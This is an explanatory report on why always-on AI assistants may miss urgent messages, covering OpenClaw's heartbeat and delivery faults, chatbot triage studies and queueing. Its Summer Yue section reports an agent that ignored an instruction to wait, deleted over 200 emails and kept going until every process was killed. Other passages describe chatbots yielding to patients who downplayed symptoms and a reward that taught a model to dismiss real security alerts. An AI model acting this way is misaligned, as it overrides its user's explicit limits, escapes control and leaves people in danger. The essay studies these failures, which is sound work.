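On average, the 13 models caught 30.5 percent of such violations. In scenarios that called for urgent action, they gave a warning or asked about the timing in only 33.4 percent of cases. When asked directly to work out the time, they answered correctly in 92.4 percent of cases. Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, catching 84.9 percent of violations and engaging with 94.9 percent of emergencies. In almost 96 percent of the test inputs, no small talk separated the rule from the request, so repetition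 can't be the main cause of the misses.

Much of the gap between the best models seems to come from how readily they flag a request. Claude Opus 5 raised false alarms on 7.0 percent of harmless requests, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 1.1 percent and caught 47.1 percent of violations. Their ability to tell violations from harmless requests, measured by d′, is fairly similar, at about 2.5 for Claude and 2.2 for Gemini. At Claude's false-alarm rate, Gemini would have caught roughly 77 percent of violations, assuming the usual normal distributions.

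These misses complicate any test for habituation, because an assistant that ignores the remark about the arm on day 63 might have ignored it on day 1 too. Only a comparison with the same remark in a fresh context would show whether the earlier calls had any effect.

### Would a model pass the tests for habituation?

Researchers can adapt the tests that separate habituation from fatigue in animals to separate copying from the effect of context length in models. A long run of trivial calls lengthens the context, and Ji reports that models tend to do worse beyond a certain context length even when the text still fits. The table gives the likely result of each test for a model whose response has already weakened.

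| Test | If the model is copying its earlier answers | If the context is too long |
|---|---|---|
| Start a fresh context | Response returns | Response returns |
| Replace the calm replies with unrelated text of equal length | Response returns | Response stays weak |
| Wait a day without changing the context | Response stays weak | Response stays weak |
| Insert a novel event before the emergency | Response may return | Response stays weak |
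| Use an emergency unlike any earlier call | Response is stronger | Response is equally weak |

A fresh context therefore can't distinguish the two causes, although it would help with both. It would not fix a misleading summary or a stored preference, because the software loads those into the new context too. Waiting also tests a model differently from a cat, whose response recovers during a quiet night. A model's response would recover only if the software happened to start a new session.

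Huang and colleagues came closest to running one of the five tests when they replaced earlier replies with GPT-5.2, though they did so for ordinary errors. Ji's varied formatting resembles the novel event, but it was used to prevent the rhythm, and nobody measured whether it restored a lost response. None of the experiments above put an emergency after a long series of trivial calls and compared it with the same emergency after varied text of equal length.

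Specificity may matter most to the woman. If copying weakens only the response to calls that resemble earlier ones, her assistant might react normally to a smoke alarm but overlook the thirteenth morning on which she doesn't feel right. Tests that use only dramatic emergencies would then miss the problem.

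## How do always-on assistants lose urgent messages?

Experiments on models would miss cases where the model writes a good reply but the surrounding software discards it. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, is useful for studying such faults because its developers publish the code and a list of fixes. The length of that list doesn't show that OpenClaw is less reliable than closed products, which may have similar problems that outsiders can't see.

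### How a heartbeat stays silent

At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a fixed prompt as if the user had written it. Under the default wording in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the model should follow its checklist if it has one, "not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and reply NO_REPLY if nothing needs attention. The software recognises that reply and sends nothing to the user. Heartbeats usually run every half hour, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models.

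This prompt makes the assistant more likely to stay silent. If the woman in the example said at breakfast that her hand felt heavy, a model that took the prompt literally might not ask about it at ten o'clock. The developers chose the threshold for speaking, and it does not get stricter over time, so this would not be habituation. Owners who want the assistant to ask how they are have to schedule check-ins separately.

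As recently as July 2026, the silent reply was HEARTBEAT_OK. Models sometimes added a few words to it, so the software needed a rule for telling padding from a real alert. In January, *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, from Clawdbot (an earlier name for OpenClaw), set the default limit at 30 characters. If 30 characters or fewer remained after removing HEARTBEAT_OK from the start or end of a reply, the software discarded the whole reply.

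OpenClaw still accepts HEARTBEAT_OK for owners whose custom prompts use it, but the limit is now 300 characters. Suppose the model replies, "HEARTBEAT_OK, though she hasn't moved since breakfast and didn't answer me." The January version would have sent this warning, but the current version drops it. According to the documentation, models should leave the phrase out of alerts, so a warning is lost this way only if the prompt is old and the model makes a mistake.

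### Collisions between heartbeats and messages

*Steered User Message Swallowed When Heartbeat Run Produces HEARTBEAT_OK* (2026) describes how OpenClaw can lose the reply to a message it feeds into a heartbeat already in progress. A user asks about the weather, and the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK to the heartbeat, then answers the question correctly. The software finds HEARTBEAT_OK, treats the whole run as an empty check and discards both replies, so the answer is in the transcript but never reaches the user's phone.

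This account is weak evidence. A program generated it from community discussions, and its sample log is dated January 2024, before OpenClaw existed. The fault is plausible, but the details may be invented. OpenClaw's *Changelog* is better evidence that replies can get lost when two pieces of work overlap. Its June 2026 entries include a fix to deliver the final reply when a queued follow-up message takes over the session.

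Two other second-hand accounts describe heartbeats interfering with users' messages. The blog post *When your agents work silently disappears* relays a report that a long prompt vanished because a heartbeat started just as the user pressed enter. No error appeared, and refreshing the page did not always bring the prompt back. *Heartbeat drift fix pr 39182 causes aggressive retry* describes a change that was meant to keep heartbeats on schedule but also meant that a heartbeat could start the instant a conversation turn ended and block the user's Telegram messages for up to ten minutes.

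Faults like these would affect trivial calls long before they affected an emergency. If a heartbeat takes 30 seconds and runs every half hour, about one message in 60 will arrive during a heartbeat. Software that discarded the answers to those messages would lose about three of the woman's 200 answers a day, but it would lose the answer to an emergency only about once in 16 years. Anyone who investigated the missing replies about bin day would therefore have plenty of warning. There would be no such warning if the model misjudged emergencies, because it could still answer every trivial call correctly.

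### Stuck messages and unconfirmed deliveries

OpenClaw (2026) confirmed several delays in its release notes for 30 June 2026. One stuck message could stop later messages in the same Telegram chat from reaching the assistant until somebody restarted the software. Other Telegram messages went unanswered until the next scheduled poll, a restart or manual repair. In March, OpenClaw had fixed a similar fault that could leave follow-up messages silently stuck after a failed turn. If the woman reported chest pain while a question about bins was blocking the queue, her message would not reach any model.

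One of the June fixes addressed a problem that grew the longer the software ran. On the Matrix chat network, encrypted connections could gradually use up the computer's memory until the software crashed, shutting down the chat channels and losing any work in progress. This affected every message, regardless of its content. The software around a model can therefore degrade over a long run, even though the model itself does not.

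Replies can also be lost during sending. OpenClaw lists a fix for a bug that silently dropped replies when a connection was closing. It also lists a fix for a bug that treated a route identifier, roughly the address on a message, as a delivery receipt. With that second bug, the assistant could record that it had alerted the woman's daughter when it had only an address for the alert.

### What the fixes protect and what they could suppress

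By default, each heartbeat adds an exchange to the main conversation. To keep exchanges that carried no information from cluttering the context, OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns* removed them by cutting the transcript file back to its length before the heartbeat. This also removes dozens of examples of doing nothing that the model might copy, but the developers did not report testing whether it made the model more responsive.

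Cutting a file back to an earlier length deletes everything added since, which could include a message the woman sent during the check. By April 2026, the developers had reversed the change. A test in OpenClaw (2026) now fails if the transcript shrinks. The software instead leaves the empty exchanges out when it assembles the context. The full record stays on disk, so someone investigating a missed emergency can see what the model did at each check.

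OpenClaw estimates that running each heartbeat in a fresh session cuts the text the model reads from about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 2,000–5,000. The fresh session drops the model's earlier calm replies, but also the woman's remark about her hand. It still includes the heartbeat checklist, which the assistant can rewrite during a check, so a misleading note there would carry over.

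Fresh sessions can also split a conversation in two. In *Isolated Sessions, Model Quotas, and Auditability* (2026), a user found that messages OpenClaw had delivered on Telegram were missing from the main transcript. Suppose the assistant asks the woman during a heartbeat whether her arm still feels funny, and she replies, "Yes, a bit worse." The main session might receive her answer without the question.

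Some of OpenClaw's rules are designed to filter out repetition. The assistant can wake when notifications on the owner's phone change, but since early 2026 OpenClaw has skipped the wake-up when consecutive notification summaries are the same. Of these cases, this comes closest to habituation, because repetition alone stops the response and a different notification restores it. However, the developers wrote this behavior as a rule, so the model did not learn it.

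The rule stops an app that keeps posting the same reminder from waking the assistant each time, but it could also hide a second emergency. If a glucose monitor posted "Low glucose" in the morning and again at night, with nothing in between, the assistant might wake only once. For some background commands on connected devices, OpenClaw instead lets a second result through even if its text is identical to the first.

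In the same code that cut the transcript, OpenClaw also skips heartbeat messages that duplicate earlier ones, so the owner doesn't have to read the same reminder every half hour. But if the daughter hasn't answered "Your mother hasn't moved since breakfast", the assistant has good reason to send it again.

Another change blocked all alerts for some owners. OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): block dm targets and internalize blocked prompts* stopped heartbeats from sending to private chats, although the checks still ran. A model could have noticed a problem and written a good alert that the software then withheld. Alerts now go to the owner's private chat by default, and if OpenClaw can't find one, it skips the check.

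The current documentation describes several other protections with similar trade-offs.

| Rule | What it protects | What it could suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a routine check while the assistant is busy | The user's messages, from colliding with a heartbeat | Checks during a long task, such as a grocery order |
| Run checks only during hours the owner chooses | The owner's sleep | Checks after a fall at night |
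| Let the model choose "notify" or "silent" with a tool | Alerts that the software might mistake for an empty reply | A warning written as ordinary text when the model has chosen "silent" |
| Start event-driven heartbeats at least 30 seconds apart and at most five times a minute | Cost and capacity, if a faulty device keeps sending events | Nothing permanently, but an urgent event may have to wait |
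| Run the check again a minute after a chat channel blocks an alert | Alerts during a brief outage | The original alert, if the model decides differently the second time |

How an alert wakes the assistant matters more than most of these settings. If a fall sensor contacts OpenClaw through an immediate web request, its alert joins the ordinary message queue. It still waits behind other work in the same session, but the heartbeat interval and chosen hours don't delay it. If the assistant checked the sensor only during heartbeats, the alert would have to wait for the next heartbeat within those hours.

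Other personal agents can also delay checks. Nous Research's Hermes agent starts a heartbeat only when the conversation is idle, according to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. This prevents a heartbeat from interrupting a reply, but a long task postpones the check. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its Cowork agent in February 2026, they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. If a task came due while the computer slept, Cowork skipped it, then ran it after the computer woke (Willison, 2026). That delay is fine for a weekly report, but it would be dangerous for checking on someone who lives alone.

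### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of a personal agent disobeying an urgent message happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director*, 2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her much larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

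Willison reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the agent running one deletion command after another while she asks what it is doing. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she told the agent it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

Yue blamed the deletions on compaction, which she said was triggered by the size of her inbox and was followed by the agent losing her instruction to wait, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. This explanation fits the weeks of good behaviour, because a small test inbox would be less likely to fill the context. But it is her own account, and CoClaw, a community site about OpenClaw, points out that the software's documentation does not establish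 how she had set up the agent or confirm that compaction removed the instruction.

It is also unclear from the agent's apology whether the instruction was still in its context. The agent told Yue that it had violated her rule, and Gizmodo reports that it also acknowledged remembering the rule. But Yue had just complained that it was deleting emails without her approval, and a model could write such an apology from her complaint alone.

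Losing the instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why Yue's messages failed to stop them. According to OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026, some queue settings hold ordinary messages until the whole run ends. If Yue's agent was using one of them, no model would have read her messages while the deletions continued.

The model could also have read the messages and carried on, and the published accounts do not show which happened. OpenClaw had also changed how it handled such messages by July. Its April release notes describe delivering all waiting messages together before the model's next step, instead of one at a time as before.

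Nothing in the case suggests that the agent had become habituated to stop messages. There is no report that Yue had repeatedly sent trivial ones, or that the agent had obeyed them promptly at first and then responded less and less. Repetition may have affected Yue instead. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says that weeks of success on small tasks had gained her trust. If compaction caused the failure, those small tasks were unlikely to reveal it.

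### Judgement or plumbing?

The table sorts these cases by whether the model misjudged the call, the call waited, or the reply never arrived. Most of the messages were not emergencies, but an emergency could have been lost in the same way.

| Case | Type of failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer discarded along with a heartbeat | Reply never arrived | Weak: a machine-written guide |
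| Heartbeat alerts to private chats blocked | Reply never arrived | Strong: the project's own code |
| Replies lost on closing connections | Reply never arrived | Strong: the project's list of fixes |
| Telegram messages held up by a stuck one | Call waited | Strong: official release notes |
| Prompt that vanished when a heartbeat began | Call waited, perhaps forever | Weak: a blogger relaying a user's report |
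| Yue's messages to her agent | Call waited, or the model disregarded it | Strong that they failed, weak on why |

The surrounding software caused most of these failures, and none is a clear case of a model reading an urgent message and judging it trivial. But lists of software faults are a poor place to look for bad judgement, because users report only the faults they notice. A missing reply is obvious, but a woman who mentions her arm and gets a pleasant answer about the crossword may not realise anything has gone wrong.

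There is one first-hand account of earlier messages changing an OpenClaw assistant's judgement. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports that when a batch of emails began with obvious attacks, the assistant became more suspicious of all the later ones, so he had to give each email a fresh context.

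## How should an assistant judge which calls are urgent?

Giving each message a fresh context stops earlier ones from affecting the assistant's judgement, but the assistant still needs a way to tell which messages are urgent. Hospitals and ambulance services have worked on that problem for decades, though mostly with people who had already decided they needed help.

### How nurses and dispatchers sort patients

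Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale with five levels. A nurse first asks whether the patient needs immediate treatment to stay alive, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, the nurse looks for reasons the patient should not wait, such as signs of a stroke, new confusion or severe pain, which mean level 2. If there are none, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests, a scan or a drip. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and the rest are level 5. Before settling on level 3, the nurse checks vital signs such as heart rate, and may move the patient up to level 2 if these signs are dangerously abnormal.

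Ambulance call handlers cannot see the patient, so they rely on scripted questions. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which ambulance services in many countries use, the handler first finds out where the patient is, what happened, and whether the patient is awake and breathing. If the patient is not breathing, an ambulance can leave before the handler asks anything else. Otherwise the handler picks a script for the main complaint, such as chest pain or a fall, and the answers place the call at one of six levels, from Omega (least urgent) to Echo (most urgent). Each ambulance service decides in advance which crew and vehicle to send for each code.

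Both systems cover danger signs first and resources last, so a shortage of scanners or ambulances does not make a stroke look less serious. Neither script includes a question about how often the patient has called before, although an ambulance service can add its own flag for frequent callers.

Before an assistant can use a script like these, it has to notice that a remark needs triage. Someone who dials an emergency number has already identified the call as possibly urgent, but the woman in the example mentioned her arm while explaining why she was skipping the crossword.

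### Why trauma services accept more over-triage

Trauma services set separate limits for two kinds of error, under-triage and over-triage. Definitions vary, but under-triage is commonly the share of severely injured patients who do not reach a major trauma centre, and over-triage the share of patients sent to one who did not need it. The American College of Surgeons has long aimed for under-triage of no more than 5 percent, while accepting over-triage of 25 to 35 percent.

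The limits are unequal because the two kinds of error do unequal harm. A patient with internal bleeding may die in a hospital that has no surgeon ready, whereas a patient with a broken wrist who goes to a trauma centre mainly wastes the staff's time. Frequent over-triage can still hurt people. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the triage advice that language models give patients, cites research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes.

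### One false alarm a day

Suppose the woman's assistant meets the trauma standard for misses by catching 95 percent of emergencies, and wrongly raises the alarm on 0.5 percent of trivial calls. She makes about 20,000 calls for each emergency, so the assistant raises about 100 false alarms per emergency, or one a day. About 1 alarm in 106 is real.

To keep false alarms to 35 percent of all alarms, as trauma services do, the assistant could raise only one false alarm about every 195 days. It could misjudge only 1 trivial call in 39,000, roughly 200 times less often than in the example. Trauma services can meet their limit because severe injuries are common among the patients they assess.

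A false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of her calls are easy to judge. At 200 calls a day, that rate means one false alarm a day. If only five of those calls are about how she feels, the assistant could be raising a false alarm on one in five of them.

By the earlier threshold formula, a 1 in 106 chance is well worth acting on. But the formula treats each alarm separately, and the daughter would receive one every day. After three months of false alarms, she might not check the next one until her lunch break.

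### What one question changes

The assistant could ask the woman a question before it contacts anybody. Suppose her answer would be worrying in 95 percent of emergencies and 10 percent of other cases, counting silence as worrying. The table compares three policies under these invented figures. In the last row, the assistant is equally good at telling calls apart but has a looser threshold, so it questions her about 2 percent of trivial calls.

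| Policy | Questions a day | False alerts to the daughter in 100 days | Emergencies that lead to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert after every suspicious call | 0 | 100 | 95% |
| Ask first, alert if the answer is worrying | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Ask after weaker signs too | 4 | 40 | 94% |

Asking the woman before alerting the daughter removes nine in ten false alerts but misses some emergencies, because the woman sometimes gives a reassuring answer when something is wrong. Asking her more often catches most of those emergencies, and the daughter still gets fewer than half the original false alerts.

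The same reasoning gives a rule for individual calls. Let p be the chance that a call is an emergency. As before, a false alert does 1 unit of harm and a miss 1,000, and suppose a question does 0.01. The expected harm of each response is then:

- Answer normally: 1,000p
- Ask first: 0.01 + (0.05 × 1,000p) + 0.1(1 − p)
- Alert at once: 1 − p

The assistant should answer normally when p is below about 1 in 8,600, alert at once when p is above about 1 in 57, and ask a question in between. If it couldn't ask, it should switch from answering normally to alerting at about 1 in 1,000. Being able to ask therefore lets it check on some calls it would otherwise have ignored, and check before sending some alerts it would otherwise have sent at once.

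These figures depend on a few seconds' delay being harmless and on the woman not minding being asked. If four questions a day annoyed her so much that she stopped mentioning symptoms, each question would do far more than 0.01 units of harm.

Wording matters too, because people play down their symptoms. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people in India, Kenya and South Africa use on WhatsApp. A language model played the patients in conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but backed down when the patient made light of the symptoms without giving any new medical information. In one case, a chatbot agreed with a simulated pregnant patient that her vaginal bleeding was not a problem because it had followed intercourse.

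Asking "Are you all right?" invites that kind of reassurance. It's better to ask "Can you lift both arms above your head?" because the woman can check. If she says she can't but it's probably how she slept, the assistant should act on her being unable to lift them, not on her explanation.

People may also leave out the important fact unless somebody asks for it. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a British trial with 1,298 adults. Three chatbots identified 95 percent of the conditions when given full written scenarios, but 34 percent when participants described the same scenarios in their own words, partly because participants often did not give enough information.

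### A ladder of responses

Asking is one step on a ladder that runs from an ordinary reply to an emergency call.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the call | Nothing suggests danger | "Is it bin day?" |
| Ask a question | It might be serious, and the answer would change what happens next | "I don't feel right today" |
| Alert a contact | Somebody should check on her soon | A crash in the kitchen, and she says she is unhurt but can't get up |
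| Call emergency services | There is a sign of immediate danger | Her arm has "gone a bit funny" and she can't lift it |

The assistant can skip steps. Once the woman says she can't lift her arm, waiting for her daughter to pick up would only delay the ambulance. In other cases, a mistake at a low step is easy to correct, such as when the woman answers that her arm is fine and she just slept on it.

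Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar scheme in *Time and Space*, in which a personal agent can handle an incoming event silently, reply to it or escalate it to the user. For reminders, the agent interrupts only if the expected value of acting outweighs the disruption. When a request is ambiguous, it works out the answer under each reading and asks the user only if the answers differ. The woman's assistant would therefore not ask which arm feels odd if either answer would lead to an ambulance. Cheng and colleagues have not built or tested this part of their design, and they leave others to decide how to value acting and how to weigh the disruption.

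### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is the best-known test of whether a chatbot chooses the right level of urgency. The study tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. In each of the 960 responses, the tool had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

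It under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies, usually by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65 percent of the cases that people could safely have monitored at home.

The 52 percent comes from only 64 responses about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It did so in none of the 128 responses about textbook emergencies, including stroke, which the researchers added after the first round of peer review. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that in one asthma case the tool named early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. The tool seems to have recognised that emergency but failed to act on it.

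In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer noted that the study included few emergencies, and said that the prompts did not resemble what a patient would write and that requiring the tool to choose a letter might distort its answers. Another expected that people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is available at all hours and does not turn away urgent questions. They also argued that tidy, complete cases probably made the test easier than real use. According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, OpenAI said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model.

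In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then tested how much the format mattered. They gave six newer models the four emergency cases behind the 52 percent figure, without the variations in race, sex and other factors.

| How the researchers asked | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
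| Rewritten in a patient's words, answered freely | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answered with a letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss was graded "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but the answer advised same-day care. Many also advised going to the emergency department if, for example, a blood-sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, 60 percent of free-text answers were conditional in this way. The original prompt required the tool to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions, which ruled out the quick second step of asking them.

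This is good evidence that the 52 percent should not be treated as a general failure rate for chatbots, but it does not show that the advice was safe. Conditional advice helps only if the patient can take the reading and act on it, and the woman in the example may be alone and confused. An assistant with access to a phone could check on her after ten minutes, which a chatbot that waits for the next message can't do.

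### Can developers simply tell the model to be more careful?

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the *Nature Medicine* cases to test separately how well models tell emergencies from other cases and what threshold they use for recommending emergency care. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in another query, for its recommendation. By default, three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, caught 94 to 100 percent of the emergencies, with false alarms on 12 to 28 percent of the other cases. ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent, with false alarms on about 10 percent.

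The probabilities from all the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from a strict threshold for referral. When they told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50 percent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

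An instruction like this would be easy to add to the woman's assistant, but it might not work precisely. The largest ratio in the experiment was 100 to 1, a tenth of the ratio in the running example, and Claude models adjusted less than instructed. Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a model's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an emergency could be far off. Yamin and colleagues suggest using cases reviewed by local clinicians to choose the threshold. A single household has too few emergencies for that, so the developer would have to use cases from many homes.

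The high hit rates rest on the same 64 variations of two illnesses as the original study, so they share its weakness. They also come from a set of medical cases in which one in nine was an emergency. Both studies presented each case on its own, and Ramaswamy and colleagues started a new conversation each time to prevent carry-over. Neither study can therefore show whether a model would judge the same symptoms differently after 199 trivial calls.

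### When a model is allowed to dismiss an alert

Computer security teams also look for rare dangers among many harmless events. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company's network, with attacks hidden among legitimate activity that resembled them. In one two-day run, detection software found 39 of 73 attacks. Language models then read the software's alerts and could close any that seemed harmless before a human analyst saw them.

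| Who could close alerts | False alerts reaching analysts each day | Alerts about attacks closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, limited by a rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

The smaller model left analysts with far fewer alerts, but it also lost 17 attacks that the software had already found, meaning no alert about them remained. More than half of the alerts in this run were real, so the rarity of attacks can't explain the mistakes.

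The rule let the model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detection software had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but let through 4.6 more false alerts a day. Canale then built a fuller system with better detection that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but in three further simulations it still lost 4 of 23.

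For the woman's assistant, the equivalent would be a short list of events that the model cannot dismiss by itself, such as a signal from a fall sensor or a report that she can't breathe. The model could still choose between asking her a question and calling an ambulance. The list would not have caught the remark about her arm, so the model also needs to judge everything else well.

A rule based on the model's stated confidence gives less protection. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. *ELICITED* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did report lower confidence when they badly under-triaged a patient. Developers would need to test each model for this pattern before relying on its stated confidence.

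Training can also set a threshold that nobody chose deliberately. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alert, a penalty of 1 for closing a real one, and a reward of 0.5 for passing a real one to an analyst. With these rewards, closing an alert scores better on average than passing it on whenever the chance of an attack is below 40 percent. The threshold in the woman's case is about 1 in 1,000. After training, the model wrongly closed 43 to 86 percent of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack, compared with 36 percent before. Canale suggests that the reward caused this but could not test it directly.

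### Should the assistant take her history into account?

A caller's history, such as the woman's small stroke last year, can help the assistant judge urgency. The Ghent nurse-call system similarly used risk factors to raise a patient's priority. Ignoring history can also do harm. If the assistant takes every harmless twinge seriously and rings the daughter each time, she may stop answering, and her mother will be no safer.

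The argument against discounting a caller's reports because her past ones were false is that it fails her on the day the danger is real. Discounting her chest pain might be right 99 times in 100, but she bears all the harm of the hundredth. She also can't correct for a discount she doesn't know about. People with chronic illnesses are the most likely to suffer, because a bad heart can cause many harmless pains as well as a heart attack.

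History can mislead a model even when it contains no false reports. In the *Nature Medicine* test, some prompts mentioned that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two levels, these remarks raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. The remarks made no detectable difference in clear-cut cases. A reassuring note left by compaction could have a similar effect, though the study didn't test stored notes.

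The ladder removes much of the conflict. Suppose the assistant knows only that all the woman's previous reports of chest pain were false. Under the earlier rule of succession and the harms assumed above, it should alert her daughter at once until there have been about 55 false reports, and after that it should ask a question first. Asking would remain better than not asking until there had been more than 8,600 false reports, or one a day for over 23 years.

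So her history can reasonably change how the assistant responds to chest pain, but it almost never justifies doing nothing. The main weakness in this argument is that it relies on asking her a question. If she has given the same worrying answers on all 55 occasions, the assistant can't use them to tell a real heart attack from a false alarm. It would then need other evidence, such as a pulse reading from a watch or a short call with a nurse.

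One practical compromise is to check each call for danger signs before the model reads any history. The history could then raise the urgency to any level, but could lower it only to the point where the assistant still asks a question. Someone with a long medical record might then face questions about every ache, so she should be able to say which ones she is tired of hearing. The assistant could ask those questions differently or send them to her daughter instead, but it would still run the check.

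### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, requires the assistant to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has restricted what else it can discuss. The document has few such firm rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote it, generally prefer good judgement, but they say clear rules make most sense when errors are serious enough for predictability to be critical. Missing a stroke seems to be an error that serious.

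The constitution also warns against reflexive caution. It gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help with emotional topics, and comes to care more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. An assistant that answered every ache with advice to see a doctor would have the same fault, and the woman would soon learn to ignore it. The constitution also asks Claude to care about users' deeper interests and to treat them as intelligent adults, which should include being patient with somebody who asks about the bins four times in a morning.

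OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One goal in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent its models from causing serious harm to users or others. This goal is narrower than helping somebody who is already in danger, because it concerns harm the model causes. A rule in the February 2025 version comes closer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists its heading as "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Under this rule, the assistant should offer safety advice and emergency contacts to a user in danger, but should not take actions that nobody has authorised. The same version asks for a patient and supportive tone when a user is struggling with a task.

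The limit on unauthorised action matters most at the top of the ladder. An assistant that follows it could tell the woman to ring for an ambulance, but could ring for one itself only if she had agreed beforehand. She and her daughter would need to decide, before any emergency, whom the assistant may call and what it may do if she does not answer.

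## In what order should calls be handled, and when should work be interrupted?

Permission to call an ambulance does not help if the assistant is busy with something else. If the woman mentions her arm halfway through a long grocery order, the delay depends on which calls the software handles first and whether it can interrupt a task it has already started.

In first-come order, each call waits for every call that arrived before it. Under priority without interruption, an urgent call moves to the front of the line but still waits for the task in progress. With preemption, the assistant sets that task aside to handle the urgent call. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Cobham, 1954) derives average waits for lines with priorities, using the example of urgent messages overtaking routine ones on a crowded communication channel. *Queuing with Preemptive Priorities or with Breakdown*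 (White and Christie, 1958) extends the analysis to preemption.

### A busy hour

Suppose the woman's assistant receives 12 calls an hour at random moments, which is roughly her average for a waking hour. Hardly any are urgent, and the assistant handles one at a time. This hour is busy because the calls average four minutes each instead of a few seconds. Their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long.

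The average waits depend on two numbers. The load, ρ, is the share of time the assistant is busy, here 48 minutes in 60, or 0.8. R is the average time left on the task in progress when a new call arrives, counting zero if there is none. With exponential lengths, a task in progress has another four minutes to run on average, however long it has already taken, so R is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 minutes. The formulas, which Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives step by step, then give these average waits:

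- First-come order: R / (1 − ρ) = 3.2 / 0.2 = 16 minutes
- Urgent calls, with priority but no interruption: R / (1 − ρ₁), or about 3.2 minutes
- Urgent calls, with preemption: R₁ / (1 − ρ₁), or almost zero

Here ρ₁ and R₁ are the same two quantities counting only urgent calls, and both are close to zero when emergencies are rare.

The average wait is sixteen minutes, even though the assistant is idle a fifth of the time, because calls arrive in clumps. A new call finds an average of 3.2 others already waiting, which take 12.8 minutes, on top of the 3.2 minutes left on the current task. These are long-run averages, and waits would be shorter in an hour that began with an empty queue. The order hardly matters when the assistant has little work. If the same calls took ten seconds each, the average first-come, first-served wait would be about a third of a second.

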